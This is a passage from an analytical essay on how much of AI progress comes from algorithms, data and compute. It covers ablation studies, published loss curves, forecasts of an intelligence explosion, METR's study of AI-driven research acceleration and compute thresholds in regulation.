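The missing gains might appear only in larger training runs. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how their losses fell as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The trend implies that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of about 77 times at the compute developers used in 2017, close to Ho's estimate of 60.

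A transformer with several of its newer components removed was less efficient than the modern version by about the same factor at every size.

The other scale-dependent change came in 2022, when DeepMind corrected OpenAI's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training data. The old advice was nearly right for the small models OpenAI had studied, but became more wasteful as models grew.

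Gundlach and colleagues then extended their trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. At that size, they estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from dividing compute correctly and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they included. Together, these multiply to about 3,360. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho's total is 6.5 times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, other innovations or errors in their trends could explain the difference.

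By one estimate, algorithms may have improved by a factor of just 20 for small training runs of 10^16 operations. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years becomes 32 times faster in a decade. For someone who could afford only small models, hardware may therefore have contributed more than algorithms did.

The transformer also changed how a network stores information about earlier text. An LSTM compresses everything it has processed into a fixed set of numbers, which it updates with every token. A transformer keeps separate intermediate results for each earlier token and can use any of them. If that is why transformers do so much better at scale, the largest algorithmic gain on the list came partly from organising memory better. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this, and the two designs differ in other ways. For example, a transformer can process many tokens of training text at once,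 which suits GPUs. This saves time without reducing the number of operations, so their figures don't include it.

### How the choice of comparison changes the rate

A scale-dependent improvement can make algorithms appear to be advancing when nobody has invented anything. Imagine that a company builds transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design every year and increases its compute 4.1-fold each time, the average growth rate for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over an LSTM would grow by 63 per cent a year, while the gain over a dense transformer would stay at 2. If the gain over an LSTM starts at 100, the figures are:

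| Year | Compute compared with the first year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 4 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

These models would show rapid algorithmic progress if compared with LSTMs but none if compared with dense transformers, and both results would be correct. The company uses the same algorithm in the fourth year as in the first, but its advantage over an LSTM grows because an LSTM would have wasted more of the larger budget.

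This changes how to interpret Ho's estimate, because compute budgets grew steadily between 2012 and 2023, and a gain that depended on compute would look like a gain that came with time. According to the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, most of the progress that Ho attributed to the passage of time required both better algorithms and growing compute.

Which older method to use as the baseline depends on the question. To find out how much methods have improved since 2012, we should compare modern ones with LSTMs. A company that wants to know whether its research is succeeding should compare each new method with the one it was already using, at the model size it plans to train. Davidson guesses that AI companies do this every few months, in which case scale dependence would inflate their estimates of progress only slightly.

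### How far the ablation results can stretch

The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. At a loss of 4.4, a model gives the correct next token an average probability of about 1.2 per cent. If the largest transformer trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 10^17 operations, so the estimates for 2023 extend the trend to about 100,000 times as much computation.

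Small errors in the exponent relating the gain to compute matter a great deal when extrapolating this far. A gain that grows by 63 per cent for every 4.1-fold increase in compute grows about 54-fold when compute rises 100,000-fold. It would grow only 20-fold if the exponent were 25 per cent smaller, and 145-fold if it were 25 per cent larger.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might narrow the gap. They give the example of an older rule for updating parameters. Most researchers thought it was much worse for transformers until others found settings that made it work nearly as well.

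*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the ablations covered only six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. It lists many that the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use, such as splitting a network into hundreds of small experts. Much of this work came after 2023, when the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends, so it doesn't contradict their account of earlier progress. But it is a good reason not to assume recent improvements are equally small.

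### Better data or better models

Training data may have contributed more than Gundlach and colleagues allowed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss would not have been a fair measure: a model predicts text best when that text resembles its training data.

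With 10^19 operations, the newer data helped as much as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the newer model designs helped as much as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of this on a logarithmic scale.

The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained programs to predict which pages would help a model most.

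By the rule drawn from PUFF, this text counts as memory, because a developer can replace it without changing the procedure that learns from it. But selecting the text takes an algorithm, so the label "algorithmic progress" isn't entirely wrong.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. Training often breaks down as models get larger, because the numbers inside the network grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. Many design improvements prevented these failures, so their benefit can't appear in small runs that would have worked without them. Selecting data carefully may also matter less for large models, which have more room to store unhelpful text.

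### OpenAI's loss curve

AI companies usually keep the details of their largest training runs secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, the loss should be a good measure of underlying progress.

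GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a loss of 0.904, which means it gave the correct next token an average probability of about 40 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to a probability of 47 per cent. An unreleased model had reached 0.732, or a probability of 48 per cent.

Most of the improvement was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the speed-up could be anywhere from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

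The loss could have fallen because OpenAI found better algorithms, improved its data or used more compute, and the chart doesn't distinguish between them. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same results plotted against training compute. If the newer models lay on the same curve as the older ones on that plot, larger training runs would explain the fall, and if they lay below it, better methods or data must have helped. Raschka also mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training text. A larger share could lower the loss on OpenAI's code without making a model better at other things.

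*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and did several larger training runs with compute it hadn't been able to use well before. As support, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

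This explanation fits the timing and doesn't require a sudden acceleration in research. If we spread the improvement evenly over the two and a half years between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.057 a year, roughly a third of the recent rate. But gw offers it only as the default explanation, to be kept unless another fits better, and attributes the improvement to both better methods and more compute without saying how much each contributed.

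There are also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some early progress, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

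### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December 2026, with an accompanying article by Jared Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 analysis at OpenAI whose advice DeepMind later corrected.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values from Anthropic's chart. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Anthropic used different text from OpenAI, so we can't compare the two companies' values directly.

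Anthropic's curve also became steeper in 2026, but much less clearly. Even with the unreleased model included, the loss fell at about 0.043 a year between April and November, about 1.6 times the 0.027 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This makes a sudden industry-wide speed-up less likely, and suggests that part of OpenAI's speed-up came from its own problems, as gw thought.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

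Kaplan accepted that loss is an excellent research tool but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. His best evidence is a set of models with almost identical losses but very different abilities. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
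| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that much of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

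The table shows that ability can rise a long way without better pretraining, but not all of the rise came from better algorithms. Reinforcement learning uses extra training compute, and o1 and o3 use extra inference compute to write out their reasoning before answering. In 2025, Ho and Berg estimated that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but the newer models cost much more to run.

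If OpenAI's pretraining improved so much faster in 2026, its models' ability should have risen faster too, but neither the Epoch index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in its trend. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering. OpenAI's progress would then have come mainly from better use of tokens while its loss was flat, and more from pretraining afterwards, so the total rose fairly steadily. Techkoll reports that METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its research reports.

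### Smaller training runs and larger research budgets

Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many used far fewer than 10^26.

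That is still up to 330 times as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. But if compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since GPT-3, a model in 2026 would have used about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, at least 14 times as many as most of Anthropic's models used.

A rough check against the other estimates makes Kaplan's claim plausible for these models. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they gained a factor of about 730 in those six years. At sixfold a year, they gained about 47,000. Compute grew by a factor of at most 330, so algorithms would account for at least 53 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale at the lower rate, and at least 65 per cent at the higher one. "Dominated" is a strong word for 53 per cent, however, and if much of the gain was scale-dependent, some of the algorithms' share would also have required the extra compute.

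Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心 reports that companies still need large amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data (training text that models write). A compute-equivalent gain compares only the final training runs, so it leaves out these uses, including the experiments needed to find the better method.

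Suppose an AI company runs 1,000 experiments, each using 1 per cent of the compute of a full training run, and finds changes that halve the compute a full run needs. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. But the experiments used as much compute as ten full runs with the old method, and the company would have to do 20 runs with the new one to save that much. Someone who looked only at the final model's training run would conclude that the company needed less compute than before, even if its total use had grown.

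Stockfish could run well on a computer from 1994, but developing it took far more test games than such a computer could have played. Everything Kaplan reported is consistent with Moravec's modest argument that fast machines help people find better algorithms.

It is harder to tell how much algorithmic progress would slow if companies had less compute for experiments. Spending on research and the efficiency of algorithms have risen together, so it is impossible to separate the effect of more experiments from the effect of better ideas, more researchers and, recently, AI systems that do some of the research. Epoch AI's figure for the growth of the world's AI computing capacity doesn't settle the question because it includes chips that serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now reports how the company allocates its compute.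 Several years of such figures from several companies would show whether those that spend more on experiments find better methods sooner.

Whether finding better algorithms takes much compute probably depends on the kind of improvement. Researchers can easily overlook a scale-dependent method if they test it only on small models. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design that cuts compute fourfold at large scale saves only about 9 per cent at 10^20 operations, so an experimenter might reasonably drop it. Finding such methods takes large, expensive trials. The improvements in data that Patel and Han measured, however, were already visible at 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the compute for a large training run of 10^26. A company could do a thousand experiments of that size with a ten-thousandth of the compute for the large run, so for improvements of this kind it would run short of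 ideas long before it ran short of chips.

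## What each account predicts about future progress

If hardware speed is what limits machine intelligence, progress should follow hardware, which has improved fairly steadily for decades. A forecaster can estimate how much computing a human-level machine needs, then extend the trend in computing prices to predict when one could be built.

If missing algorithms are the main limit on AI, progress should come in jumps, whenever someone has the right idea. In 2007 McCarthy reported that most AI researchers thought human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and that "therefore it cannot be predicted" when it will come.

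The memory account leads to two different forecasts, depending on what limits progress. Storage capacity can be extrapolated in the same way as speed. But if the difficulty lies in how a system organises and adds to what it knows, progress has to wait for a specific advance. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel estimated an even chance that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does by 2032. He had no trend to extend, so he was guessing when someone would solve the problem.

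### Moravec and Kurzweil on hardware

In 1976 Moravec thought the hardware gap could close within a decade. By his own account, computers had been improving tenfold every five years. A millionfold gain would take thirty years at that rate, so his forecast required much faster progress, which didn't come. The 100,000 PDP-10s he considered equal to human vision would have performed tens of billions of instructions a second. In 1986 the fastest supercomputer peaked at about two billion arithmetic operations a second, and a typical AI researcher's machine ran about a million instructions a second.

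Moravec's next forecasts were better, and the one he made in 1998 was very accurate. In 1988 he expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by about 2010, and in 1998 he predicted that affordable machines would do so by the 2020s. He put the necessary speed at 100 trillion instructions a second. In 2022 Nvidia released a $1,600 graphics card for video games that performs about 80 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or more than 150 trillion 16-bit ones.

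His prediction about memory was less accurate. By his rule of one megabyte of memory per MIPS, a machine of this speed would have 100 terabytes. The graphics card has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of that.

A home computer with this card also doesn't match a person's general abilities. The strongest AI systems of 2026 have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but they run on many larger chips. Still, highly capable AI arrived in the decade Moravec named. Hardware speed alone can't explain the timing, because a supercomputer had reached 100 trillion operations a second by 2005. By the 2020s, however, many researchers could afford that speed and use it to test ideas. His successful forecast therefore fits his modest argument, that fast machines help people find algorithms, better than his stronger claim that the algorithms were already known.

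The inventor Ray Kurzweil also based his forecasts on hardware trends, but he called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" in *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He estimated that the computing a dollar could buy doubled every year, while programmers' productivity doubled only every six years. Over thirty years at those rates, a dollar would buy about a billion times as much computing, and programmers would be 32 times as productive.

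Kurzweil expected researchers to find the algorithms by copying the brain, and to have detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. With five years left, neuroscientists are far from that, and AI companies have not needed such models because they trained large networks on text instead. Kurzweil was wrong about the main route to the algorithms, though he did mention neural networks as a way to get complex behaviour without programming every detail.

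In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of Turing's imitation game by 2029. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires much longer interviews, but his date now looks reasonable, or even late.

### Cotra's model and Yudkowsky's objection

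In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a much more detailed model of this type to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of this. The lowest estimate was about 10^24 operations, roughly what a brain performs while a child grows up. The highest was about 10^41, her estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She then projected how fast algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend, and arrived at a central date of around 2050.

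The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a new version of McCarthy's objection to Moravec. He argued that the amount of computing a brain uses is a very poor guide to how much a machine will need, because the machine will work differently. An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but nobody could have calculated the date of the first flight from how much energy a bird uses. He also thought that new methods would change how much computing is needed in ways that no smooth trend could capture.

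Cotra had included algorithmic progress but assumed it would halve the necessary compute only every two to three years, a four- to eightfold gain between 2020 and 2026. A threefold gain each year, which is near the low end of recent estimates, compounds to about 730-fold over the same period. In 2022 she moved her central date to about 2040, and by November 2026 she was writing about the possibility of superintelligence within a year.

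The error supports Yudkowsky's view that algorithms were the weakest part of the model. But he offered no better way to predict progress, and training compute turned out to be a useful guide to how well language models would perform. McCarthy's forecast has a similarly mixed record. Nobody in 2007 could have predicted when the transformer would be invented, and it was probably the most important new idea of the following decade. Once researchers had it, however, progress was fairly smooth and predictable for years, partly because the transformer's advantage over older networks grew as companies used more compute.

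### Patel's change of mind

Patel had long argued that models were less useful because they couldn't retain what they learned from experience. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

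Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In autumn 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, when only two years earlier models had struggled with school competitions. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that there was little evidence models could ask profound questions or open up new fields. Patel agreed, but thought this would matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better.

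He gave the transformer as an example. Researchers had already seen the value of *attention*, the method transformers use to pass information between distant parts of a text. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If persistently searching through known ideas can produce advances of that size, the supply of algorithms depends on how much research people and machines do, and forecasters could roughly predict it, as they do for hardware.

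The comparison with mathematics is weak because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but a new training method may show its full benefit only in a large, expensive training run. AI researchers could have far more ideas than they can test.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thought that missing learning abilities made models less productive, and that people were wrong to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. But he had changed his mind about the order of events. If AI can do AI research without continual learning, it may help to invent continual learning.

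### Could AI improve itself without more chips?

In 2007 McCarthy thought an AI system might one day make itself more intelligent by thinking about AI, but that existing programs weren't good enough to begin. Researchers now call the extreme version a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI finds better AI algorithms faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This is possible only if better algorithms can bring large gains without more hardware, so it is a direct test of the three accounts.

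*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts. Some expect several years of AI progress in a single year. Others expect faster progress but think that a bottleneck, such as the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms or a shortage of compute, will prevent runaway acceleration.

Many models of the process depend on a number called *r*. Davidson gives a common way to estimate it:

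r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If research inputs have doubled every year while algorithmic efficiency has doubled every six months, then r is 2. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so inputs have to keep growing to maintain the pace, but only half as fast as efficiency.

If AI takes over all the research, and the efficiency gains also reduce the computing power needed to run AI, then each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Inputs then grow as fast as efficiency, which is more than enough to maintain the pace, so progress speeds up. If r were 0.5, inputs would have to grow twice as fast as efficiency to maintain the pace, but they would only grow equally fast, so progress would slow down. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is therefore r = 1.

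### Why scale-dependent algorithms lower r

Past figures may overstate r because they include scale-dependent gains that grew as companies increased their training compute. Training compute would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion, so a new method would have to improve performance at the existing scale.

Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The company calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so it reports that its algorithms became about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the extra computation, it should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the algorithms became only 2.5 times as efficient.

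Davidson expects the real correction to be small because he thinks companies compare methods every few months. In his example, though, the correction reduces the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would lower an r of 1.3 to 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. Even a small correction would matter a good deal if the true value of r is close to 1.

Nobody outside the companies has the data to do the corrected calculation, and Davidson asks the companies to publish it. Epoch AI warns that existing estimates of algorithmic progress could change by almost a factor of ten if some of their assumptions were relaxed. That uncertainty is larger than the correction in Davidson's example.

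### When experiments need more chips

If people and AI systems run out of chips to test their ideas, more thinking may achieve little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard model from economics to work out when this would stop an explosion:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. θ is a constant. The function F combines compute and labour, and its value depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ.

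When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily, for example through better-designed experiments. An explosion is then possible if φ + λ is greater than 1, which is the same as r being above 1. Whitfill and Wu call the evidence on this condition mixed. When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually becomes useless without more compute, and an explosion would need φ above 1. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could also have produced one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

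"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate was therefore high, at 2.58, and labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

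But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even though each operation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of operations, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

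The data don't show which of the two is right. There were only 27 observations, and the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments stayed constant, so their second estimate could be badly wrong.

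A formula between these extremes comes from Ryan Greenblatt. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to study one company:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour quadruples and compute stays fixed, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. Doubling the pace with the same compute takes about 3.5 times the labour.

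The formula corresponds to a σ of 1. Keeping the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45 but changing σ gives these results at fixed compute:

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 4 times the labour | Progress with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times | about 380,000 times |
| 1 | 2.1 times | about 2,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

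The first three rows are so close at four times the labour that a company could hardly use its own results to tell them apart, but they are completely different at a million times the labour. A moderate speed-up from AI today is therefore poor evidence about whether an explosion would follow.

Even in the second row, the threshold is higher than it first appears. If r comes from a period when labour and compute were both growing, but only labour can grow during the explosion, r has to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

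*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds human labour, data, and the compute for training and running the AI to compute for experiments as possible bottlenecks. For instance, if people still had to do a tenth of the original work, even infinitely fast AI could make the whole process at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better AI gradually reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Forecasts can therefore differ simply because the models include different bottlenecks.

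### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from inside an AI company became available in November 2026, after a small team from METR had spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. The team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

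The estimate of twice the pace is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasons for the figure of 80 per cent.

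The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included.

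If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half the growth, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms also takes experiments as well as researchers' labour, and if the two matter equally, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times, and she raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

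Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of such gains. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

Other estimates were lower. Anthropic said its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had made them at least twice as productive, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Before METR's assessment, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely. He defined a fourfold gain as help worth as much as having every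 employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

Tadepalli accepted that Anthropic had accelerated but concluded that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration. He reasoned that researchers who produce ideas faster need more compute to test them, so the company would have had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in step with their productivity.

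The share could fall that far if AI labour and research compute grew by the same factor. Greenblatt's formula then assigns 55 per cent of the credit to labour and 45 per cent to compute. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by 0.55 gives AI a share of 44 per cent.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because Tadepalli was writing about the compute used for experiments. If the question is what caused the acceleration, AI could reasonably get credit for both parts, since it made the extra experiments worth running. But in a software intelligence explosion the company couldn't buy more chips, so only the part due to labour would remain.

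### Slower and faster forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for a runaway process is too weak to justify much confidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. He doubts that AI could keep improving through many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. His central estimate for full automation is 2040.

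His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of an explosion above 50 per cent. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would become fully automated in 2027. He also expected weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once progress accelerated. On his view, then, better algorithms would remove the limits central to the memory account.

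Erdil's forecast isn't slow by the standards of earlier decades. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions will be easy to check, but they will be weak evidence about who is right on the intelligence explosion. A better test would be whether a company could keep accelerating its progress after its research compute stopped growing.

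### Laws that count training compute

Some laws also use training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies its main duties to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25. Compute is an attractive basis for a rule because developers can estimate it before training, whereas they can measure dangerous abilities only afterwards. But a fixed threshold works only if models of similar ability continue to need similar amounts of compute.

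Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train weakens that assumption. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point in California, but has favoured 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains models more efficiently.

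Lowering the compute threshold helps for a limited time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today will need 10^25 in about two years. If they become six times as efficient each year, that drop will take about 15 months. The threshold would have to keep falling to cover models with the same abilities, and it would gradually apply to smaller developers. But if much of the gain appears only in large training runs, small developers will catch up more slowly than these rates imply.

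The disclosure also worried supporters of international agreements to monitor large groups of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), backslashN feared that unmonitored computers might soon be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest could have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that even with the latest improvements, a company would need about that many to match Fable 5.0, a model from earlier in 2026. Monitoring could therefore remain useful if the most dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models.

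McCandlish argued that rules should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Tadepalli's analysis points to another option, limiting the compute that companies use for research. A company could keep every training run below 10^25 operations and still use thousands of times as much compute on experiments. A rule that counts only the final run would miss those experiments.
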